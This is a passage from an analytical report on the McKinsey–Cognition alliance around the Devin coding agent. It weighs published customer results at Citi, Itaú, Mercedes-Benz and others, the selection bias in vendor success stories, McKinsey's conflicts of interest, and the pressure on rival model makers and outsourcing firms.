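- a good internal platform for building and releasing software

DORA's research also relies on surveys, and Google, which runs DORA, sells coding tools and cloud platforms. DORA's list overlaps with McKinsey's recommendations on shared systems, automated checks and attention to the product's purpose, but does not include teams of two to four people or new job descriptions for most staff.

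A client could therefore begin with precise requirements, small changes and better tests, which are useful even if Devin performs poorly and easy to reverse. Merging jobs and breaking up teams is harder to undo, especially if the people who understand an old system leave. It makes sense to try that with a few teams first and compare them with teams that keep their old structure.

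## What companies that use Devin report

Itaú Unibanco, Brazil's largest bank, set out to compare teams that used Devin with teams that did not, but dropped the comparison. Other companies with published results have mostly measured Devin against a plan, an estimate or the previous year. Much of the work involves old software, some of it written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that is still used on many large companies' mainframes.

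| Company | Work | Reported result | Compared with | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey Logistics | Rebuilding part of a transport system | 37% lower cost, about a third more throughput | A conventional rebuild | Odyssey and the two sellers |
| Citigroup | Coding by 14,000 engineers | 30% less spending on technology vendors | The year before | Citi's chief executive |
| Mercedes-Benz | Modernizing over 200,000 lines of COBOL | Eight days | An estimate of eight months | Cognition |
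| Itaú | Migrations, security fixes and tests | 20–30% more throughput | Not stated | Cognition |
| Comarch | Rebuilding a 20-year-old business system | None yet, 18 months planned | Not applicable | Plan reported by Dina |

### Odyssey Logistics

Odyssey arranges freight for industrial customers such as chemical and metals companies. Part of its transport management system ran on Microsoft Access, a desktop database program, with forms written in Visual Basic for Applications, Microsoft Office's built-in programming language. *Cognizant & Cognition save 37% at Odyssey Logistics* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how a seven-person Cognizant team used Devin to convert these parts into modern cloud software. Devin also wrote tests, documentation and release pipelines. Cognizant's engineers reviewed each change before merging it.

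The latest phase moved order intake and every stage of a shipment onto Odyssey's newer platform. It is now live, so it is stronger evidence than a pilot whose code was never used. Odyssey had first tried the approach on a separate old application, and the team finished in 21 days. Without the size of that application or an earlier estimate for the work, it is unclear whether that was fast.

Cognizant (2026) called the 37% a "net" cost saving when it announced the results on 23 September. That should mean Odyssey had already subtracted what it paid for Devin and for Cognizant's team, but Lagonsin's account doesn't include dollar amounts or list the costs.

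The rise in throughput accounts for only part of the saving. A team that works a third faster needs 75% of the time, so the project costs 25% less if the team's monthly cost stays the same. For the project to cost 37% less, the monthly cost, including Devin, must also be 16% lower (0.63 ÷ 0.75 = 0.84). Odyssey may have compared the seven people with a conventional team of nine or ten. That could be fair, but the result then depends on a guess about how many people the project would have needed without Devin.

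Odyssey's budget and schedule left little room for a conventional rebuild, so it might not have paid for one. In that case, it got a new system it could not otherwise have afforded, rather than a 37% cut in an existing bill. The new system may be worth more to the company than such a cut, but its value is harder to price.

Cognizant says it develops entirely new software five to six times as fast with Devin. The gain of a third at Odyssey is a better guide for the alliance's clients, because the team there had to preserve the rules of a working business. Levy, Cognition's head of partnerships, said the Odyssey project "directly proves the business case" for autonomous AI engineering. One project that the sellers chose to publicise can't prove that, especially without figures for faults since the launch or the hours people spent on review. Still, Odyssey's chief information officer says the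 company is now applying the model more broadly, knowing what it cost, so it is probably satisfied.

### Citigroup

Citi started using Devin in July 2025. In American Banker's *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers*, the bank's chief technology officer, David Griffiths, said Citi would begin with simple, repeatable tasks: upgrading software libraries, applying patches, translating code between languages, and writing tests and documentation. Griffiths said Devin could do certain tasks two to 20 times as fast, while regular users of GitHub's Copilot assistant became 5% to 15% more productive. He advised against asking Devin to build a complicated feature from start to finish. Models have improved greatly since then, so that advice may no longer apply.

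By October 2026, 14,000 Citi engineers were using Devin. Cognition's *Financial Services* page still promotes the rollout to 40,000 developers, which was Citi's whole developer workforce in 2025. Even 14,000 is a very large deployment, though the figure doesn't measure how often each engineer uses Devin.

Citi's best-known result comes from its earnings call on 13 October. Shao reports that Jane Fraser, the chief executive, said Devin had made in-house development more efficient. She then said that Citi had been bringing work in-house and that its spending on technology vendors had fallen by 30% in a year "as a consequence". In her account, then, the move in-house directly caused the fall, and Devin helped make that move practical. finanzen.at's *Citigroup* (2026), a summary of the call for investors, gives the same account. In these remarks, Fraser did not say how much of the fall was due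 to Devin.

The 30% figure is probably reliable, because executives of listed companies can face legal action if they mislead investors. But a company can spend less on vendors without saving as much overall. Suppose a bank cuts its vendor bill from $100 million to $70 million, spends $20 million more on its own staff and pays $1.5 million for Devin. The $30 million cut is 20 times Devin's price, but after subtracting the extra staff spending, the saving is about seven times the price. If half the work would have moved in-house without Devin, the return is about three times, which is still a good investment.

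Citi was planning to use fewer outside workers before it had Devin. In March 2025, Reuters reported that the bank intended to cut contractors from about half of its technology workforce to a fifth. Other changes could also have lowered Citi's spending on vendors. On its July earnings call, Citi (2026) said that expenses were falling because much of its "transformation", a long overhaul of its systems and controls, was winding down. Large overhauls often depend on outside contractors, who leave when the work ends. Citi had also sold its consumer business in Poland and spent more than $800 million on severance in six months.

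Citi's programmers also use AI tools other than Devin. Citi's *A stronger bank, built to perform* credits AI tools for 30,000 developers with freeing about 100,000 hours a week. American Banker had reported the same figure when Citi was just starting to introduce Devin, and attributed it to automated code reviews by another tool.

In its December funding announcement, Cognition said Devin was "driving 30% savings" in Citi's technology vendor spending, with a return of more than 20 times, but did not mention the move in-house. Wu has also projected that Citi could save about $1.5 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026* (2026). Citi has not reported such a saving.

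If Cognition calculated Citi's return from that $1.5 billion, Citi would be paying less than $75 million a year for Devin, or about $5,400 per engineer. Another bank would need to check both the price and the $1.5 billion before using them in a business case. Wu also said customers' own analyses usually put the return at six to 15 times their spending, so Citi's return would be unusually high even among the results Cognition cites.

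EconoTimes also reports that Citi launches products built with Devin 30% to 40% faster than earlier ones. This measure is closer to what a client wants to know, but the products may have differed in size and difficulty.

### Mercedes-Benz

Mercedes-Benz had the largest speedup of the group. Cognition's *Engineering in the fast lane* (April 2026) first reported that, in a four-week pilot, Devin analysed more than 200,000 lines of COBOL and reduced "modernization time" from an estimated eight months to eight days, making the work about 30 times as fast.

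A month later, in the funding announcement that PYMNTS quoted, Cognition described this as an eight-month modernization project. In the December press release carried by Business News This Week, Devin had "completed" the work in eight days. The wording grew more definite, but none of the three versions includes a description of what Devin delivered, which could have been an explanation of the old code, a first conversion into another language or a tested replacement. Cognition doesn't say that Mercedes-Benz put the result into use.

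A different project suggests that the eight days probably did not cover a full replacement. Cognition's *How Devin Is Modernizing COBOL at Fortune 500 Companies* (2026) describes how an unnamed carmaker, one of the world's ten largest, moved a customs program from COBOL to Python. The carmaker gave Devin the old program's inputs and outputs. Devin wrote a Python version, ran it on the same inputs and corrected it until the outputs matched. Moving the 25,000 lines, an eighth of the amount in the Mercedes-Benz pilot, took months, although some of that time went on refining Devin's instructions. Cognition estimates that using Devin cut the cost of the carmaker's migration by 73%.

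COBOL is also unusually hard for a coding agent. It normally runs on mainframes, so Devin can read it but not run it on its own virtual machine. The models were trained on little COBOL because companies rarely publish it. And two programs may use different names for the same data, so changing a customer number means tracing it through every program that handles it.

Cognition said in April that Devin could migrate batch jobs, which run on a schedule and have known inputs and outputs, such as an overnight settlement run. It estimated that these make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations. It said agents could not yet reliably migrate systems that serve users in real time, because the rules in these systems are intertwined with decades of data and the systems are hard to copy for testing. More capable models have been released since, but a bank considering the Mercedes-Benz figure should find out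 whether it comes from batch jobs or real-time systems.

The pilot was also small by Mercedes-Benz's standards. ZenML's *LLMOps database* describes one of the company's mainframe applications, which has about 5 million lines of Java and COBOL, 25 times as much code as Devin analysed. The application serves more than 8,000 users in 150 countries and connects to other systems through more than 20,000 interfaces, and a new version could break any of them.

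Jonas von Malottki, the carmaker's chief information officer, said in the December release that tools like Devin help it modernize "in days what traditionally took months". His endorsement and the company's decision to expand its use of Devin suggest that the pilot impressed people there. But neither shows how much of the eight months' work Devin did, and eight months may have been an overestimate.

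### Itaú

Itaú's results are more useful for forecasting because they cover both single projects and the whole bank. Cognition's *How Itaú Deployed AI Across the SDLC at Global-Finance Scale* reports that Itaú moved 59 services from Microsoft's .NET platform to Java six times as fast as it otherwise would have, at a fifth of the cost. One team migrated 800 database objects five times as fast. But across the bank, throughput rose by 20% to 30%, and the time from starting a piece of work to finishing it (cycle time) fell by 10% to 15%.

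Amdahl's law explains the difference. If migrations took a fifth of the engineers' time and became six times as fast, while everything else stayed the same, the bank would get 20% more done. The alliance's clients should therefore expect a much smaller gain across the whole company than the headline figure for a single migration.

Cognition says Itaú dropped its comparison between teams because the comparison assumed engineers would use Devin for separate tasks, but they kept finding new uses for it. That is a good reason to measure all of a team's work instead of single tasks, but not to drop the comparison group. Within five months, nearly 1,000 developers were waiting for access, so the bank could have drawn lots to decide who got it first and compared them with those still waiting.

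The bank watched what happened when teams committed fully to Devin. One team delivered two releases in three months, twice as many as planned. The bank may have picked an unusually keen team, and the plan may have been cautious.

Itaú's tax-number project shows how much human preparation can go into a success. The Brazilian government required companies to accept letters as well as digits in corporate tax numbers. Itaú's COBOL specialists first traced the number through the bank's systems and found about 20 variations of it. They then wrote detailed instructions for Devin, including COBOL's limit on line length. Cognition says the bank changed hundreds of programs with no errors in live use and finished three months before the deadline. This is one of the few published cases with any figure for faults.

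The bank also says Devin automatically resolves about 70% of the security weaknesses that its scanning tools find. Engineers still review the fixes, so the process is not fully automatic, and Cognition says many of the findings were of low complexity. This is still a sensible use of an agent, since the scanner can check whether the warning has gone away.

### Comarch's plan

Dina reports that Comarch, a Polish software company, wants to use Devin to rebuild its 20-year-old ERP XL system in 18 months. Companies use enterprise resource planning (ERP) software to manage their accounts, orders and stock. If the 18 months began with the alliance's announcement, they will end in May 2028.

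Comarch is also working with McKinsey, so its project is the closest public example of what the alliance sells. We can't yet tell from it whether the combination works, because Comarch hasn't published what it expected the rebuild to cost or how long it would have taken without the two firms. Details of the changes McKinsey made to the teams would also help, since Devin alone might have produced much of the gain.

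When Comarch finishes the code will matter less than when its customers can use it. A company that has run its accounts on ERP XL for years may have its own reports, add-ons and connections to other software that all have to keep working. Comarch also has an advantage over most of the alliance's clients because it is a software company and designed the old system itself, whereas an insurer may have nobody left who understands its claims system.

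### Which work recurs

Most of the large gains come from translating or upgrading old code, the repetitive and easily checked work that Cognition recommends for Devin. Besides the cases above, Cognition reports that the Japanese games company DeNA completed its first legacy migration six times as fast. The projects Citi chose first also fit this pattern.

Documentation is another common use. A large American healthcare company had millions of lines of COBOL for processing claims, but the engineers who wrote them had retired. In one session, Devin worked out that a section of a program existed to prevent duplicate transactions after an interruption, according to Cognition's COBOL article. A new team could easily have removed that safeguard by mistake. Documentation may be a good first project for a cautious client, because the company benefited without having to deploy any code Devin wrote.

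Reports about new products are fewer and harder to compare. Itaú's treasury department had no front-end programmer available, so it gave Devin a written specification for a pricing calculator's screens and had them in use within a day. Cognition says Eight Sleep, which makes temperature-controlled mattress covers, produces three times as many data features and investigations with Devin. Both companies did work they might otherwise have postponed, but neither result is strong evidence of how well Devin can build a large new system.

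### How success stories are selected

Cognition decides which customers to feature, and the customers have to agree. A company whose project went badly is unlikely to volunteer. Suppose 100 projects produce results spread evenly between a 20% loss and a 50% saving. The average saving is 15%, but the best five average about 48%. If a website featured only those five, a buyer could come to expect about three times the average saving, even if everything on the site were accurate.

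Bloomberg reports that Gap, the clothing retailer, estimated that Devin had helped it recover "millions in sales that could have otherwise been lost to downtime". Cognition made the claim stronger in its December announcement, writing that the sales "would have been lost". Gap sells about $15 billion of goods a year, or roughly $40 million a day, so a few million dollars may amount to a few hours of sales. Bloomberg does not explain how Gap made the estimate.

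In the same announcement, an engineer at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI, says they are at least 10 to 15 times more productive with Devin. This is one person's impression, so it is weak evidence of the company's gains.

### Failed and abandoned deployments

None of these accounts describes a large company that tried Devin and gave it up, probably more because companies seldom publicize failed projects than because few projects fail. Some of McKinsey's respondents reported lower productivity with AI, so some of Cognition's many customers have very likely been disappointed too.

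The best-known unfavourable trial came from a small research laboratory, not a large company. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Answer.AI (2025) reported that Devin failed at 14 of 20 tasks, succeeded at three and had unclear results on the other three. Its researchers also found it hard to predict which tasks would succeed. Devin and its models have since changed so much that the success rate is obsolete, but the report is still useful because it includes the failures that customer stories omit.

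Cognition describes in detail one failure by competing coding agents. Itaú tried them before it used Devin for the tax numbers, and they broke COBOL's formatting rules and produced code that failed on the mainframe. Engineers had to watch every session and correct the mistakes by hand. Devin had detailed instructions from the bank's specialists, but Cognition does not say whether the other agents had the same help, so the difference in results may be due as much to the instructions as to the agents.

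A company considering the alliance could ask both firms to introduce it to a client that reduced its use of Devin or stopped after a pilot. It could also ask how many pilots the firms have started, how many led to software in daily use, and what happened to the rest.

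## How the product is sold, and whose interests are involved

A programmer can sign up for Devin with a credit card, but selling it to a bank with 10,000 engineers means persuading the executives who control the budget. McKinsey already advises many such executives, which makes it useful to Cognition and gives clients a reason to ask whose interests its advice serves.

### What a consultancy adds to a sale

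Software salespeople often start with engineering managers, who may like Devin but can't redesign product managers' jobs or cancel an outsourcing contract. When McKinsey announced its alliance with Cursor, it promised to involve everyone from the chief executive to the developers.

Consultants also write the business case, which sets out what a purchase should cost and return. For example, an insurer with 2,000 programmers who cost $85,000 a year each spends $170 million a year on them. If they got 10% more done, the gain would be worth $17 million a year on paper, enough to justify a large contract. The case depends almost entirely on the 10% estimate, and the consultants who make it may get more work if the board accepts it.

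The consultancy then supplies people to carry out the change, because the client's own managers already have full-time jobs. It also gives the client someone to blame, since an executive whose project fails can tell the board that McKinsey recommended it. The venture capitalist Mo Koyfman says companies want "a throat to choke", according to Mint's *AI needs management consultants after all*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2026.

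AI companies need this help because many clients buy their products but use them very little. In a McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000 employees in summer 2025, about two-thirds said their organisations had not begun to spread AI across the business.

### The firms that deliver projects with Devin

In the McKinsey alliance, the client's own engineers normally direct Devin and review its work. Cognition's other sales partners are mostly IT services companies, whose engineers use Devin on a client's project and hand over the finished software.

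Cognizant is building both Devin and Windsurf, Cognition's code editor, into its engineering platform. Synechron, which works for banks and insurers, offers Devin as part of its services. Its agreement also covers joint sales programmes, pilots at clients and shared research, according to FF News' *Synechron Partners with Cognition to Bring Autonomous AI Engineering*. CFOtech US's *Synechron teams with Cognition to bring Devin into banks* (2026) dates the deal to February. Endava expanded its partnership with Cognition the same month. *Improving and Cognition Announce Strategic Partnership* (Stephens, 2026) describes a deal with Improving, a Dallas consultancy.

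| Partner | Date in 2026 | What the partner does with Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizant | 28 January | Uses it in client projects, starting with modernization |
| Improving | 18 February | Leads clients in stages from first use of AI to autonomous agents |
| Synechron | 20 February | Supplies it to financial firms with engineers whom Cognition has trained and certified |
| Endava | February | Makes it a core part of its own method for delivering software |

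Infosys also uses Devin in its projects. Cognizant and Synechron did not announce prices or a formula for sharing revenue with Cognition, so a client can't tell from the announcements how much of its bill pays for Devin.

A client that hires Synechron can hold one company responsible for delivering software that works. Under the McKinsey alliance, McKinsey is responsible for the advice, Cognition for the product, and the client's engineers for the code they merge. The client keeps more control and learns more about using Devin, but also takes on more of the risk.

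### McKinsey's other alliances

Cognition is one of many technology companies that McKinsey works with. McKinsey's *Forming alliances for impact in the age of generative AI* also lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce and SAP. Parloa, which makes AI for customer service, announced an alliance with McKinsey in October (Parloa, 2026). Four of McKinsey's alliances overlap most with what Cognition sells.

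| Partner | What McKinsey contributes | Published payment terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (February 2026) | Strategy, workflow redesign and engineers who work at the client | None |
| Google Cloud (April 2026) | Industry knowledge, planning and joint teams with Google | Fees that depend on outcomes, and shared funding of initial assessments |
| Cursor (July 2026) | Team redesign, training, measurement and its own add-ons for Cursor | None |
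| Amazon Web Services | Strategy and change management in a joint team | Fees that depend on outcomes, for projects worth $1 billion or more to the client |

Of McKinsey's other alliances, the one with Cursor, a direct rival of Devin, is the most similar to the Cognition alliance. Four months before the Cognition alliance, McKinsey offered to work with Cursor to measure a client's current performance, choose the workflows where agents could help most, redesign the teams and track the results. McKinsey also uses Cursor in its own business and is building reusable skills and agents for it. If those add-ons don't work with Devin, McKinsey has a reason to recommend Cursor, where it can reuse them.

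McKinsey plans to compare companies by combining its own data with the usage data that Cursor's software collects automatically. A client choosing between Cursor and Devin should ask whether McKinsey has equally good data on both.

McKinsey's alliance with OpenAI covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. McKinsey says its engineers will create a "tight feedback loop" between clients' projects and OpenAI, to speed up research and product development. This could help clients get problems fixed, but a bank would want to know what McKinsey passes on to OpenAI.

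McKinsey describes "cofunded value assessments" with Google Cloud, which lower a client's upfront cost. If Google pays for part of an assessment, it is helping to fund the study a client uses to decide whether it needs Google's products. Google also gives McKinsey early access to its models and receives feedback on them. In the Amazon alliance, McKinsey ties its commercial model directly to outcomes but does not explain how it would calculate $1 billion of "client impact".

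These companies also hire from each other. Brian McCarthy, the Cursor sales chief whom McKinsey quoted in July, had moved to OpenAI by September to run its worldwide sales (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*).

### McKinsey's financial stakes

McKinsey probably doesn't own part of Cognition. The Standard's *AI startup Cognition valued at US$78 billion in $3 billion funding round* names the lead investors in December's round, and Chowdhry's *Cognition Raises Over $1 Billion At A $26 Billion Valuation* gives a longer list of May's investors. McKinsey is on neither list, but the lists don't cover every shareholder, so it could still hold a small or indirect stake.

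McKinsey has a stake in a business that competes with Cognition. OpenAI (2026) names McKinsey as an investor in the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI launched on 11 May and controls. That company sends engineers into large organisations to build systems with OpenAI's models. OpenAI began by agreeing to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 such specialists.

The deployment company's work isn't limited to software development, so it only partly overlaps with Cognition's business. But its method is very close to McKinsey's in the Cognition alliance. The company first diagnoses where AI could create the most value, then chooses a few workflows with the client's leaders. McKinsey has therefore invested in a company that competes with both its own consulting and Cognition's product.

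Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) offers two explanations for why the consultancies McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini invested in the new business. They may get a better understanding of OpenAI's plans, which they can share with clients, or OpenAI may have persuaded them to help fund a business that will replace them. Both could be true, since a consultancy that expects to lose some work to OpenAI may prefer to own part of the company that gets it.

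Axios also reports that investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* cites a Financial Times report that the 17.5% is an annual return for the private-equity investors, so McKinsey may have different terms. If McKinsey has these terms, its return depends less on each sale than an ordinary shareholder's would, which weakens its incentive to steer clients towards OpenAI.

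The size of McKinsey's investment is not public. The Russian business publication Инк notes that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' shares or the names of four of the 19 participants.

McKinsey also has a financial interest in its alliance with AppliedAI, an Abu Dhabi company that automates office processes. At the end of the May announcement, McKinsey (2026) disclosed that it "has a financial interest linked to the performance of AppliedAI", which could mean shares, options or a payment that depends on sales. AppliedAI doesn't compete directly with Devin, but the disclosure shows that McKinsey sometimes profits from a partner's success as well as from its own fees. McKinsey's announcement about Cursor includes no such disclosure, so McKinsey probably has no similar interest in Cursor.

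Firms commonly hold stakes in competing AI businesses. Goldman Sachs, which uses Devin, has backed both OpenAI's deployment company and a similar venture by Anthropic. Bain Capital helped lead the investment in OpenAI's company, while Bain Capital Ventures has invested in Cognition. An investment bank or fund can back competitors without much difficulty, but this is harder for McKinsey because its clients also pay it to tell them which product to buy.

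### The conflict of interest

McKinsey publishes research on the problem and sells the solution together with a partner's product. In the Cognition alliance, it also helps set the baseline for judging the results.

At each of these steps, some honest answers would cost McKinsey money. The client's tests may be so poor that it should spend a year improving them before buying any agent. Its engineers may be able to manage the change without consultants. A product from a company outside McKinsey's alliances may suit the client better, or the client may need to stop because the first project failed. McKinsey's consultants may give these answers when the answers are right, but they have a financial reason not to.

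McKinsey's research also serves as sales material. The firm found that 62% of organisations were experimenting with AI agents but only 23% had scaled one up. It used these figures to argue for OpenAI's platform in February and AppliedAI's in May. The figures suggest that many companies are stuck at the experimental stage, but they don't show that either product would help.

McKinsey's main example of AppliedAI's results shows how a flattering measurement can go unnoticed. A European chemicals company used to need about two weeks to register a new supplier, and McKinsey reports that this fell to "under five minutes of active processing". The two weeks included time spent waiting for replies, but the five minutes do not. Suppose the old process took four hours of work spread over two weeks, and the new one takes five minutes of work spread over three days. The work would have fallen by 98%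 and the total time by less than 80%. Both would be excellent results, but the published comparison sets the old total time against the new working time, which makes the improvement look larger.

There is no public evidence that McKinsey has given a client bad advice in order to sell Devin, but the alliance is less than three weeks old, so few clients could have found out if it had.

### How well the reply holds up

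McKinsey can answer that it works with several competing suppliers and so has little reason to favour one. It can make part of its fee depend on the project's success. Its clients are large companies with experienced purchasing departments, which can test the products themselves and hire someone else next time. Because McKinsey depends on repeat business, it has more to lose from a bad recommendation than it could gain from one sale. A consultant who has already introduced Devin at several companies knows where it fails, while an adviser with no ties to the industry may have to learn that at the client's expense.

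McKinsey's range of partners is a good reason to doubt that it will push Devin on everyone. If Cursor works better for a client, McKinsey loses little by saying so, because the client can still hire it. But McKinsey's interests in its partners aren't equal, given its investment with OpenAI and its add-ons for Cursor. All these partners also sell AI or the computing it runs on, so having more of them doesn't protect a client that shouldn't buy an agent yet.

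Fees that depend on results are a stronger answer, if the client measures the results properly. The client and the consultancy agree on a measurable goal, such as a cut in costs, and part of the fee depends on reaching it. The client usually still pays a fixed minimum. According to the Miami Herald, Michael Birshan, who runs McKinsey's British business, told reporters in November 2025 that about a quarter of the firm's global fees work this way. Neither McKinsey nor Cognition has disclosed whether their alliance uses such fees.

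Suppose McKinsey charges the insurer $1 million plus 10% of whatever the programme saves. If projects that would have cost $20 million cost $16 million with the programme, the saving is $4 million. McKinsey earns $1.4 million and the insurer keeps $2.6 million.

| | Accurate baseline | Inflated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost without the programme | $20 million | $26 million |
| Actual cost with the programme | $16 million | $16 million |
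| Measured saving | $4 million | $10 million |
| McKinsey's fee | $1.4 million | $2 million |
| What the insurer really keeps | $2.6 million | $2 million |

With an inflated baseline, the insurer pays McKinsey $600,000 more for the same software. A results-based fee encourages McKinsey to choose good projects and work hard on them, but also to set the baseline high. Having an independent party set the baseline would remove much of the incentive to inflate it.

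Large clients can compare coding agents more easily than small ones. Before hiring McKinsey, a bank with 10,000 engineers can give Devin, Cursor and Codex the same 50 tasks and record what each agent's work costs, including review, so that no adviser influences the choice. A company with 300 engineers may not be able to spare the people. Even the bank will find it hard to compare ways of redesigning a team, because it can't easily reorganise the same team twice.

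The prospect of repeat business protects clients best against failures they can see. An insurer will notice and complain if Devin never produces a usable claims application. But if the project saves 10% when a cheaper approach would have saved 15%, the insurer will probably never know, and it may hire McKinsey again.

A buyer could ask the two firms to answer the following in writing before it signs:

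- Does McKinsey, or any fund that invests for its partners, have a financial interest in Cognition, Cursor or a business that OpenAI controls?
- Does Cognition pay McKinsey for introductions, for usage of Devin or for part of the initial assessment?
- Which other agents did McKinsey consider for this client, and why did it reject them?
- How many of McKinsey's recent clients chose each agent, and how many did it advise to wait?
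- Who sets the baseline, who calculates the result, and how much of the fee depends on it?
- What may McKinsey and Cognition reuse from the project, such as instructions for Devin or data on the client's performance?

Инк reports that Ishraq Khan, who runs the AI coding company Kodezi, recommends similar limits for clients of OpenAI's deployment company. These include limits on who may see the clients' data and where knowledge about their operations goes after the contract ends. McKinsey should be able to answer the questions about ownership and payments in a few lines. If it refuses, the client can still hire it to redesign teams but should choose the agent without its help.

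### Competition from the companies that supply the models

Cognition needs partners such as McKinsey because its main suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic, want the same customers. OpenAI has a coding agent, Codex, and introduced another agent, Dots, in 2026. Anthropic has Claude Code and introduced Duet the same year. Dots and Duet run continuously, can direct coding work and compete with Devin Bots.

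A model company also has an advantage on price. Suppose a task uses $10 worth of a model at the public price, but running the model costs its maker only $4. The maker could charge $8 for the finished task and keep $4. Cognition would lose $2 at that price unless it had negotiated a discount or could use a cheaper model. This is one reason for Cognition to train its own models and stay free to switch between other companies' models.

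Wu is also counting on the product around the models, which he told Shao becomes more valuable as models improve because engineers need better ways to direct and inspect the growing amount of work. That is plausible, but OpenAI and Anthropic can build such products too. If one of them raises its prices or restricts access, Cognition can protect itself by switching to another supplier. Switching protects it less if both do so, because Cognition's own models still do worse on large and difficult jobs.

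The laboratories also use consultancies to reach large companies. In February 2026, OpenAI formed its Frontier Alliances with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Accenture and Capgemini. The consultancies set up dedicated teams with OpenAI certification, and OpenAI gives them technical help and information about future products, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's big enterprise push needs systems integrators*. OpenAI later committed $150 million to a partner network that includes BCG, Bain and Accenture, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited by 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*.

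OpenAI's deployment company has another way to reach customers, through its investment and consulting partners. These partners have backed more than 2,000 businesses, and an investor can encourage a company it owns to become a customer. TechInformed reports that Bain's private-equity clients will get priority access to joint work with the deployment company. BBVA, a Spanish bank, says one OpenAI engineer helped it raise the accuracy of a credit-risk tool from under 60% to 80%. BBVA is also an investor in the deployment company, so its praise isn't independent.

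Anthropic made a deal with the consultancy Deloitte in 2025. In May 2026 it formed a $1.5 billion services venture with Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, according to Dr. Web's *Mit McKinsey gegen McKinsey*. The article also reports that Google has promised $750 million to support its implementation partners.

By November 2026, Cognition's largest rivals already had several ways to reach the corporate leaders McKinsey can introduce. The alliance helps Cognition catch up, but it can't stop rivals from reaching those leaders, because McKinsey also works with OpenAI, Google and Cursor.

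### The firms that lose work

Companies have long paid outsourcing firms to maintain and modernize their software, and coding agents threaten that income. The clearest public example so far is Citigroup, which has cut its spending on technology vendors while bringing work in-house.

Cognizant and Infosys sell this kind of outsourced work and also use Devin. Whether Devin helps or hurts them depends largely on how clients pay. Suppose a project takes an outsourcing firm 90 months of engineers' labour. Each month of labour costs the firm $6,000, and the firm charges the client $8,000 for it. Devin reduces the labour to 60 months and costs $40,000, which the firm passes on to the client without a markup if it bills by time.

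| Arrangement | Client pays | Firm's costs | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing by time, without Devin | $720,000 | $540,000 | $180,000 |
| Billing by time, with Devin | $520,000 | $400,000 | $120,000 |
| Fixed price of $600,000, with Devin | $600,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

If the outsourcing firm bills by time, Devin cuts the firm's profit by a third, so the firm has little reason to use it well. At a fixed price of $600,000, the client saves $120,000 and the firm also earns more. But competitors can buy Devin too and may offer to do the project for $500,000, so the extra profit may not last. A client whose outsourcer uses Devin should therefore ask for a fixed price and renegotiate it when the contract ends.

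An outsourcing firm can't avoid the problem by refusing to use agents, because its clients could then go to a rival or do the work themselves. Cognizant's chief executive said in January that AI already generated 30% of the company's code and that he wanted to reach 50%. Cognizant can also earn money from clients that lack the staff to manage Devin, as it did at Odyssey Logistics.

Companies that sell finished software face a related threat. Nearly a third of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said they had built software with coding agents instead of buying it, according to TechRadar's *Well it's about time*. Fortune (2026) suggests that this could strain relations between software vendors and the consultancies that work with both the vendors and OpenAI. McKinsey also has alliances with Salesforce and SAP, so it has ties to the vendor when a client asks whether to replace either company's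 products.

Cognition can profit whether a client runs Devin itself or pays an outsourcer such as Cognizant to run it. The choice matters much more to Cognizant, because every client that learns to manage Devin alone needs fewer of Cognizant's engineers.
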